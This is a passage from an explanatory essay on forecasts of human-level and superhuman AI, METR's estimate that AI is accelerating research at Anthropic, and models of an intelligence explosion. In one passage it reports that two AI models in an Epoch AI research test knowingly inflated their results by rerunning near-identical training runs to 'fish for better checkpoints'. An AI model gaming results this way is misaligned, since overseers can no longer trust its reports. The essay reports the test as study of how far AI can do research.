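The year 2050 therefore leaves out a one-in-five chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Multiplying the experts' two answers gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches one half only in the late 2050s. (This treats the medians as if a single person held them all, which is not quite right.)

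In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published by the AI Futures Project on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast a different event, the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher". They expect it much earlier, in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. The term means, roughly, AI so capable that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the best researchers in the world without any AI.

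The definitions explain part of the gap of more than 20 years. A company could have an AI that replaces its own researchers before accountants and lawyers could buy one that was good enough and cheap enough for their work. But Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. That is close to LEAP's definition of AGI, for which the experts' answers imply about 20% by 2039. Unless such an AI would take a decade or more to get from the laboratory to the market at a reasonable price, the two forecasts conflict.

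The LEAP panel also gave its forecasts half a year earlier, before METR estimated that AI was already speeding up AI research at Anthropic, so some panellists may have changed their forecasts since.

Some researchers think AGI is already here. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports on an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers. About 22% answered that AGI exists now, and another 24% expected it within two years. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including tasks outside its training, at least as well as a well-trained person. The sample is small, so the percentages are rough, but researchers who can try the same systems evidently disagree about whether AGI already exists.

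### What researchers told earlier surveys

Experts polled in 2012 and 2013 gave even odds of "high-level machine intelligence" by some time between 2040 and 2050 (Müller and Bostrom, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, 2025). In that poll, the term meant machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person.

Later surveys kept the term but raised the bar. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defined it as the point when machines without human help can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". They were dating the first of the three stages. (The RAND report, most of whose text language models drafted, attaches the older and easier definition to the later surveys in one place.)

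For several years the answers hardly changed. The combined date was 2061 in 2016 and 2060 in 2022, or 2059 by the method AI Impacts used at first. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate 2019 survey that also gave 2060. The survey's organisers also resurveyed 2016 participants and found that, three years before ChatGPT, their combined date had moved back from 2062 to 2076.

The predicted dates then quickly moved earlier. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports on the newest round, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. In that round, the date for high-level machine intelligence was 2042. Over eight years, researchers' estimate of the time remaining had shrunk from 45 years to 18, whereas from Good to Kurzweil the predicted date had kept moving later.

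AI Impacts also asked other respondents when machines would be able to take over every occupation. Their answers were many decades later than the answers about tasks. This is inconsistent, because occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation too.

| Survey | Even odds that machines can do every task | Even odds that machines can do every occupation | Gap |
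|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Sarma and colleagues attribute the later dates to the fact that full automation of labour also requires economic deployment, but the survey asked when every occupation would become automatable, not when employers would have automated it. Portfolio reports that the people who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and wording may contribute. Perhaps the word "occupation" makes people think of the job that would take longest to automate.

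Whatever the cause, changing the question moved the date much further than the most eventful years in AI's history did, which is a good reason not to treat 2042 as what researchers really believe. The trend is more trustworthy than either date, since both have moved closer to the present in each round since 2022.

The survey's sample also has limits. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published in leading venues, and about 10% replied, leaving 1,580 respondents after it removed people invited by mistake. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. If they expect faster progress than other researchers do, the survey's forecast dates are too late. The forecasts are also two years old.

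### The dispute over LEAP's wording

LEAP also had a wording problem. In 2025 its organisers gave panellists three scenarios to work with, describing slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI up to the end of 2030. In a forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, Yarrow (2025) objected that even the slow scenario assumed a great deal of progress. In it, AI could handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots could load a dishwasher in some homes. Yarrow argued that the lack of an option for stagnation could itself push people's answers towards fast progress.

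Yarrow later also objected that the institute had misinterpreted the panel's answers. Panellists had estimated what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, pick each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a share of votes is not a probability, since a candidate who is likely to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

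One of the LEAP report's authors replied that the slow scenario also covered anything slower, because panellists were choosing the "best matching" description. The author said that more scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse, that other questions left room for very low progress, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true. The author defended reading the answers as probabilities as long as the words "best matching" accompanied them, and explained that asking people to predict the panel's later verdict makes it possible to reward them for accuracy even when no objective test exists.

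In December 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute nevertheless corrected its report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. *Introducing LEAP*, also from the institute, now has the same correction.

Yarrow was right about vote shares. It is harder to know whether the slow scenario distorted the answers, because nobody gave the same panel a different set of scenarios. At least in mathematics, later events weakened the complaint that the slow scenario was too ambitious. In that scenario AI rarely found new solutions to difficult problems, but within a year actual AI was finding many. The 2026 AGI question avoids the confusion over vote shares because it is directly about the probability that a majority of the panel will agree. The outcome still depends on how future panellists read the definition.

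### *AI 2027* and its revisions

The AI Futures Project's forecasts are worth following in detail because the group publishes its reasons and has revised its dates both earlier and later. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over programming and then AI research by 2027, setting off an intelligence explosion. The team considered 2027 the single most likely year for this outcome, but many readers took 2027 for the median, the date by which the team thought this outcome more likely than not. The median comes later than the most likely year if a forecaster also thinks the event might take decades.

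By January 2026 the team had moved its forecasts later, to the early 2030s for AI that programs autonomously and 2034 for superintelligence, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, which retells a story from The Guardian. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, said the team's estimates were already later than 2027 when the scenario came out and were now a little later still. The Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that the team reviewed its predictions the next month and found that AI had advanced at about two-thirds of the scenario's pace.

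The AI companies were still aiming for early dates. HotNews' *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) quotes Sam Altman as saying in October 2025 that OpenAI had an internal goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but might fail completely at this.

The team's forecasts then moved earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI that an AI company would keep using for programming even if the alternative were to keep its human software engineers instead. Between the start of 2026 and April, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. New models had continued the faster growth in METR's time horizons that began in 2024, so Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time from five and a half months to four.

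After seeing what Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could do, Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. (This stricter standard requires a model to succeed 80% of the time.) If the time horizon doubles every four months, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

In August 2026 the team added a method that does not use time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, look at "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the gain is the uplift minus 1, and the simplest version of the model assumes that this gain doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The gain then has to grow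 from 1 to 19:

time needed = 5 months × log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 21 months,

which leads to May 2028.

The date depends heavily on the starting uplift, which nobody knows well. In an internal survey at Anthropic, employees' estimates averaged 4. METR found only 1.04 to 1.2 in a study, but believes this is too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The same calculation gives September 2027 if it starts from 4 and May 2029 if it starts from 1.2. If the gain takes ten months to double instead of five, starting from an uplift of 2 gives early 2030.

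The three authors weighed this method against others and arrived at quite different forecasts for the automated coder, all on the assumption that developers go as fast as they technically can:

| Author | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

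Less than three months later, everyone on the team expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. This is a more demanding milestone than the automated coder, so Lifland's expectations had moved at least two years earlier. The main reason was METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic. Even the most aggressive version of the team's model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November.

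A forecaster with a wide range should update when evidence comes in, and the new date lies inside all three of the ranges from August. But the episode shows that the median dates had little precision, since a few months of data, or one person's impression of a new model, shifted them by a year or more. The 4% is more serious, because an outcome with such a low probability under the model suggests that something in the model is wrong. The team says so too, and has looked for the fault without reaching a firm conclusion.

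The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He thinks much of this revision should have come months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing their pace of development in public. He also thinks some people are now overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and notes that small changes in the rate of exponential growth can shift a forecast date by a lot.

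### How past forecasts have done

It is too early to score forecasts for 2050, but many shorter-term forecasts have reached their target dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares 18 months of progress with what various groups had expected. Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, includes his own forecasts.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
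| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% solved by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: about 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Just over 3 hours by early May 2026 |
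| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effect by now | No large effect |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Only the heads of AI companies were generally too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they predicted for six months ahead took six to 18 months. *AI 2027* also did well. By August 2026 its authors judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Its revenue forecast was too low. It projected annualized revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

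Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread test scores. If scores grow by a constant factor, a score that doubles from 2% to 4% will take the same time to double from 10% to 20%, so a forecast of 12% would be far too low.

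Forecasts made only a year ahead look better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares a survey's median forecasts with results at the end of 2025. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters expected 60% on simple computer tasks and 62% on a cybersecurity test, but the results were 72.6% and 82%. They were roughly right on some tests, but their large misses were again underestimates.

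Older forecasts also put milestones too late. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that in 2022 experts expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030. It reached that standard in 2025. A reader commenting on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* points to milestones that researchers in the 2022 survey still thought were five years away. ChatGPT passed some of them within months, and AI had clearly reached at least one before the survey came out. The reader acknowledges that researchers' 2016 forecasts had done reasonably well until then.

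Mathematics was the biggest surprise. In 2025 LEAP asked experts for the chance that AI would by 2040 solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts said 81% or more and a quarter said 30% or less. Researchers in AI Impacts' survey of December 2024 were more sceptical. Their median date for AI to solve an open problem of that kind was about 2054. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

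In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that solves the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. AI agents found the proof. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had forecast something similar in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had dismissed the idea as "pure fantasy".

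This favours the optimists on the panel, though a single event is limited evidence about who forecasts well. Someone who said 81% gave the outcome 2.7 times as much probability as someone who said 30%, so a reader who had trusted the two equally should now favour the first by odds of 2.7 to 1. The early date is more informative. If each had assumed the same chance in every year up to 2040, the optimist would have given any one year about 10%, and the doubter about 2%. The solution came about a year after the survey, so it probably surprised most of the optimists too.

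Todd had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. Forecasters who assumed the same about mathematics may be assuming it about other kinds of research, and should reconsider their dates for those fields. It is less clear what the proofs imply for AGI as LEAP defines it, which has to master every non-physical occupation. Developers can train AI on mathematics more easily because a computer can check a proof, but nothing comparable can check a teacher's lesson or a manager's decision.

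In Todd's review, the only forecast that nearly everyone got right was that the economy would not visibly change. This was easy to predict because whole economies seldom do within 18 months. The forecast will become a real test only if capabilities keep growing while GDP and employment stay on their old paths. For now, the record fits the division into stages, since forecasters expected the capabilities to arrive later than they did but were right that the effects on society would take longer.

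### What a date can carry in a plan

The case for steering depends on the change coming soon enough for people alive today to affect it. Even the slower current forecasts support this. The LEAP experts' answers imply about a 60% chance of AGI by 2065, when most people now in their twenties should still be alive. Only the answers to the survey question about every occupation put the date near the end of the century, and that question sets a higher bar than AGI.

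Dates matter more when a plan takes time. For example, a programme to train a new generation of AI safety researchers by 2039 has about an 80% chance of finishing before AGI arrives, on the LEAP experts' figures. If the AI Futures Project is right and nobody slows development, the programme will very probably finish too late. Someone who finds the two groups equally credible would put the chance that AGI arrives first at somewhat over one half. They should plan using that probability rather than the midpoint between the two groups' dates, a year that neither group considers especially likely.

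The 2027 forecast also depends on what people do. It assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, though Lifland and colleagues urge the companies to do so. The date is a warning about how little time there may be on the present course. It is not evidence that a slowdown would fail, and a successful slowdown would not make the forecast wrong.

A forecast date for one stage of machine intelligence can't be used as the date for another. A government that took 2027 as the year of mass unemployment might spend heavily on the wrong problem, and a company that planned its model security assuming little would happen until 2050 might leave dangerous capabilities exposed.

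Mowshowitz concludes that a plan is bad if it depends on superintelligence arriving after 2027, or if it fails when superintelligence takes longer. Preparing for the earlier date is hard, since few institutions can do much in a year. It matters most if AI that can do research quickly improves itself, because people would then have little time to correct their plans once such AI exists. If progress stayed gradual, getting the date wrong by several years would do much less harm.

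## How fast change could be once AI does AI research

When AI will take over AI research is a separate question from how fast things will change afterwards. Suppose a government needs two years to understand a new kind of AI and pass a law about it. At AI's recent pace, the law will take effect two years behind the technology. If progress becomes ten times faster, the law will be behind by 20 years of progress at the old pace, and people may have had no chance to correct their mistakes along the way. Speed also affects how far one group can pull ahead. At ten times the pace, a company six months ahead of its rivals would have a lead worth five years of earlier progress.

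People usually expect such speeds because of Good and Vinge's argument that machines able to design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion. Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Economists have since turned the argument into a model in which an explosion occurs only under certain conditions.

### The feedback loop step by step

The model starts with software efficiency, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines as the inverse of the computation developers need to train an AI to a given level. If a new method gives the same result with half the computation, software efficiency has doubled. It rose 700-fold in seven years, doubling about every nine months, as measured by the computation needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

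Better software lets a company train more capable AI, or run more copies of it, on the same chips. The AI can then do more of the company's research, which improves the software again. But good ideas tend to become harder to find, so how fast progress goes depends on which effect is stronger.

Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. To double efficiency once, researchers must multiply their total effort by 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before. Now suppose that AI does all the research and that research effort grows in step with software efficiency. After each doubling of efficiency, the AI gets through twice as much work per month. Each doubling therefore takes

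2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before.

If *r* is 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last. If the first takes 12 months, the next three take about 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months, and an endless series of doublings would take about 41 months in total (12 / (1 − 0.707)). If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the last, so progress slows down even though AI does all the research. The dividing line is *r* = 1, where progress continues at a steady exponential rate.

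| *r* | Second doubling | Time for a 32-fold gain | Time for a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.5 months | 2.8 years | 3.3 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 5 years | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 16 months | 9.9 years | about 53 years |

Progress can speed up even if each improvement is harder to find than the last. When *r* = 2, for example, each doubling takes 41% more work than the one before, but the AI works 100% faster.

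An explosion would also widen a lead. Suppose two companies both follow the path with *r* = 2, one starting six months after the other. When the second company starts, the leader's software is about 1.4 times as efficient as its own. Thirty months later it is nearly five times as efficient, and three months after that, 16 times. With *r* = 1, the ratio would stay at 1.4. But the leader would keep this advantage only if it could protect its methods. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher if a company built one soon.

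Efficiency cannot really become infinite after 41 months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published by the research group Forethought, gives the exact condition for a growth curve to reach infinity by a finite date. The lengths of successive rounds of improvement must add up to a finite time, while the gains add up without limit. A toy model that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published in 1985 meets this condition and reaches infinity after four years, the sum of rounds lasting two years, one year, six months and so on. If every round takes at least some fixed time, the curve cannot reach infinity by a finite date, however large the gains are.

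In practice, each round of improvement takes time because developers have to train models and run experiments. Suppose each doubling of efficiency takes at least three months. With *r* = 2, this minimum doesn't affect the first five doublings. After that, efficiency grows 16-fold a year, and 41 months from the start it is about 170 times its initial level. Such a limit keeps efficiency finite but still allows very fast change.

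### Limited compute, slow experiments and physical limits

The most doubtful assumption in this calculation is that research effort grows in step with software efficiency. AI researchers need chips to run experiments as well as to think, and better software doesn't increase the number of chips. A thousand brilliant AI researchers sharing one cluster may spend most of their time waiting for results.

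Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by describing the loop with elasticities, each of which is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. They add up two effects of a 1% rise in software efficiency on the rate of further improvement. The direct effect is how much easier or harder it becomes to find the next idea. The indirect effect, which goes through AI, is the effect of efficiency on AI capabilities multiplied by the effect of capabilities on research. If the total is above 1, AI progress keeps accelerating even without more people or chips, which they call "self-sustaining acceleration".

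With *r* = 2, the direct effect is 0.5 and the indirect effect is 1, for a total of 1.5. If a shortage of chips for experiments halves the indirect effect, the total falls to 1 and progress no longer accelerates, even though *r* has not changed. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the direct effect has been well below 1, so they have needed more and more researchers to keep growing. Studies of software have also found the direct effect too weak to sustain acceleration. The case for an explosion therefore depends on how much AI contributes to research.

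Other shortages could weaken that contribution. If AI is poor at judging which ideas are worth trying, human researchers will become the bottleneck. Developers could run short of good training data, although some researchers think most software progress consists of getting more out of the same data. A booming AI industry could pay for more chips, but factories and power stations take time to build.

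Any task presumably requires some minimum amount of computation, so software efficiency cannot keep doubling forever, and *r* must eventually fall. Nobody knows how close today's software is to that minimum. An explosion that stopped after ten doublings would still make software about 1,000 times as efficient.

AI could also become much better at improving AI without becoming much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, such as writing faster training code, from the "broad" ones that most of the economy needs. If only the narrow ones improved explosively, researchers would see their benchmark scores soar, but little would change in hospitals or on building sites.

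### How much AI is already speeding up AI research

The best evidence that the loop has started comes from Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the evaluator METR studied the company's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews with key employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3.

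METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It attributes perhaps 80% of the current speed-up to AI, but says other causes probably mattered a great deal in late 2025.

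Lifland and colleagues work out from this that AI alone is making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. The arithmetic is easy to check. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, the extra speed is 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7. (Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model also gives a figure of 1.7, but there it means the speed-up from all causes, before METR added newer models.)

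To speed up progress 1.7-fold, employees must become much more than 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on compute. If the pace of progress grew with the square root of research labour, for example, they would have to become 2.9 times as productive. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated productivity from the code that Anthropic's contributors merged, which was eight times as much per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that the code is as good as before, Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

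In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considers these estimates very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally.

METR's estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and AI may be improving more slowly at other kinds of work. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive by comparison. But some growth rates have risen further recently, and the index has sometimes understated how fast real-world effects were growing.

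Outsiders cannot settle these doubts, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. McCandlish said that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. This concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

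METR found no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress within 12 months. But it isn't confident in this finding, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether the acceleration can continue.

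METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which also examines what Anthropic told the public in August, agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold. If a company with full access to its own data can be late to recognise an acceleration, a government that relies on published reports will probably recognise it even later.

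A new training method can produce a long period of faster AI progress without any feedback loop from AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found that capabilities jumped when companies introduced "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Since then, reasoning models have improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models on three of the four measures studied, with no acceleration on the fourth. The change coincided with heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computation at the time of answering.

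Even if METR is right about the cause, a 1.7-fold speed-up is not an intelligence explosion, which requires each improvement in AI to increase AI's help with research by enough to bring the next improvement sooner. If that help stayed constant, progress would be faster than before but would not keep accelerating.

Cunningham and colleagues calculated that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual effect, based on what engineers report, was about 9%. Over ten points, that would make research about 2.4 times as productive, whereas the threshold requires a fourfold increase. The feedback loop therefore appeared too weak in September 2026, but they found that it was getting stronger. Both numbers are uncertain, so the gap could be smaller or larger than these estimates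 suggest.

### Whether AI can do research on its own

The calculation with *r* also assumed that AI does all the research, but at Anthropic people still do some of it. Employees told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly reports that the company's model Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is much weaker at choosing goals.

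The research group Epoch AI tested whether two AI models could find a better way to train an AI model after its initial training (Owen 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Human researchers had recently found one, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither of the tested models had seen this method. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips, a strong existing method to improve on, and no internet access.

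OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. The 15% accounts for the fact that Sol's method slowed training considerably. A more generous assessment put Sol at 35%. According to Owen and Bye (2026), a shorter account of the same test, even Sol's small gain seems to have come from copying older methods.

Both models also reported inflated results. They repeated nearly identical training runs and took advantage of chance variation, which can make a useless method look good. Their written reasoning shows they knew this. Fable 5 wrote that it was repeating runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Owen and Bye point out that people would have to check all such research carefully, which removes part of the benefit of automating it.

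Epoch AI then tried GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, newer models whose training data probably included the human solution. They did better but did not fully match it, so the idea was hard to carry out even for models that had probably seen it. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar weakness. In that study, agents spent six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers and did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

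These tests are consistent with METR's findings, because an assistant that writes code and runs experiments can double a company's pace without being able to choose a good research question. The tests suggest that the loop still needs something from people, and as long as it does, progress cannot run much faster than people can supply it. But Epoch AI's test covered a single invention, and companies already use stronger models internally. Owen and Bye expect rapid improvement, noting that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. Repeating the test with each new generation of models would show whether AI still needs people for this part of the work.

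### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

The philosopher David Thorstad set out the best-known sceptical case, *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), before most of this evidence existed. Thorstad defines the hypothesis as the claim that self-improving AI agents will soon exceed ordinary human intelligence by orders of magnitude, and argues that such a strong claim needs strong evidence, which its leading philosophical defenders have not provided. The paper does not try to prove the hypothesis impossible.

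One of these defenders, David Chalmers, argued that small differences in design ability can have large effects. He observed that Alan Turing helped to invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. This comparison is little evidence of whether returns would stay high through many rounds of improvement. Bostrom reasoned that intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort applied to improving it, divided by how strongly the system resists improvement. His formula yields an explosion only if resistance rises more slowly than effort, and that condition needs evidence.

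Thorstad also gives reasons to expect growth to slow. Good ideas become harder to find, and a research process can move only as fast as its slowest essential part. Computers face physical limits, including component size and energy use. Very large increases in computing power have brought only modest, steady gains at tasks such as chess and weather forecasting, so computing power could grow exponentially without intelligence doing the same.

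As evidence that ideas become harder to find, Thorstad cites the semiconductor industry, which needed 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s to keep doubling chip density every two years. This is weaker evidence against an explosion than it seems, because density doubled about 20 times over that period while research effort doubled about four times. So *r* in the model was around 5, far above the dividing line. Progress would have accelerated if denser chips had supplied a matching increase in chip researchers, but the researchers were people, and their number does not double with every generation of chips.

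The bottleneck objection is more serious, since a bottleneck can stop an explosion even when *r* is high. METR found no bottleneck at Anthropic, which weakens the objection a little, but one might appear only after AI has taken over more of the work. The objection about modest gains also depends on how one measures intelligence. Computers' chess ratings rose steadily, which looks slow on a graph, but in that time they went from losing to club players to beating the world champion.

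Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's *Rebooting the Singularity* describes the singularity hypothesis as the claim that a period of rapid technological progress will begin once AI can contribute to AI research. The paper answers sceptics partly by separating a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one that requires less growth. It argues that the weak version is much easier to defend and almost as worrying for safety. It also presents evidence from machine learning that strong growth is plausible.

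*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* argues that the most extreme versions of the hypothesis are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly change AI enough in a short time to matter for safety. This middle position seems the most reasonable. A few years' worth of progress in six months would already be too fast for most regulators, so someone planning for a dangerous technology does not need to know whether AI will become thousands of times more intelligent than people.

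The evidence since 2024 has also shifted the burden of proof. When Thorstad wrote, AI speeding up AI research was mainly a prediction, but it has now been observed at one company. Thorstad's question of whether such growth can last remains open, because a year of faster progress is too short to show how strongly returns will diminish.

### Routes beyond the human level

In *From AGI to ASI*, Google DeepMind researchers Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) informally describe superintelligence as a system more capable than a large organisation of people. They consider several ways developers could get there from human-level AI (AGI): giving an AGI much more compute, discovering a new kind of AI, having large numbers of AGIs work together, or letting AI improve itself. Not all of these routes need a feedback loop, and developers could follow several at once.

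The first route needs only existing trends to continue. Computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, and investment in AI hardware about 2.5-fold a year for the last decade. Software has become about three times as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these trends increase "effective compute" about 11-fold a year. Effective compute is the amount of computing a developer would need to get the same results without better software. Genewein and colleagues round the growth down to tenfold a year, which compounds to ten billion-fold over a decade.

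Spending cannot keep growing that fast for long, since growing 2.5-fold a year for ten years would multiply it almost 10,000-fold. But even if investment stops growing, better hardware and software could cut the cost of running an AI system at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a job that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. Almost anyone could then use capabilities that only governments and the largest companies can afford now, even without an intelligence explosion. Society would still have to adapt quickly, but it would have years to do so.

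It is harder to say how much more capable AI would become. If each further step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, tenfold annual growth in compute produces only one step a year. If ability grows in proportion to compute, it grows exponentially. Genewein and colleagues consider both possible, along with anything in between. They also point out obstacles that affect the routes differently. High-quality training data could run out, although AI might learn from data it generates in simulations and the real world. More advanced systems might need so much more compute that companies could run only a few copies, which would limit large groups of AIs and automated research.

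A feedback loop could add to these trends and make growth faster than exponential. Genewein and colleagues expect some friction to bend the curve into an S-shape long before it reaches infinity, but do not know where the bend would come. They think AI might bring a series of upheavals instead of a single change, as breakthroughs spread through one science or industry after another. They also stress that a superintelligence would not be all-powerful, and might be unable to stop ageing or upload a human brain.

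In a 2025 pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how likely a threefold acceleration of AI progress was before 2029. The survey defined this as a two-year period in which effective compute grows by as large a factor as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave it a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%. When they assumed that AI would outperform people at month-long research projects, the medians were closer, at 20.5% and 18%.

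Their views on the consequences stayed far apart. The survey asked about extreme events such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, or world energy use doubling within a year. For each event, the median expert gave a probability above 18%, and the median superforecaster gave one below 0.5%. The gap remained when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. Many superforecasters expected physical barriers and human intervention to prevent such extremes, while the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived. With only 18 participants, the percentages are rough, but the two groups clearly disagreed more about how faster AI progress would affect society than about how likely it was.

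## What machine intelligence could do to work, wealth and political power

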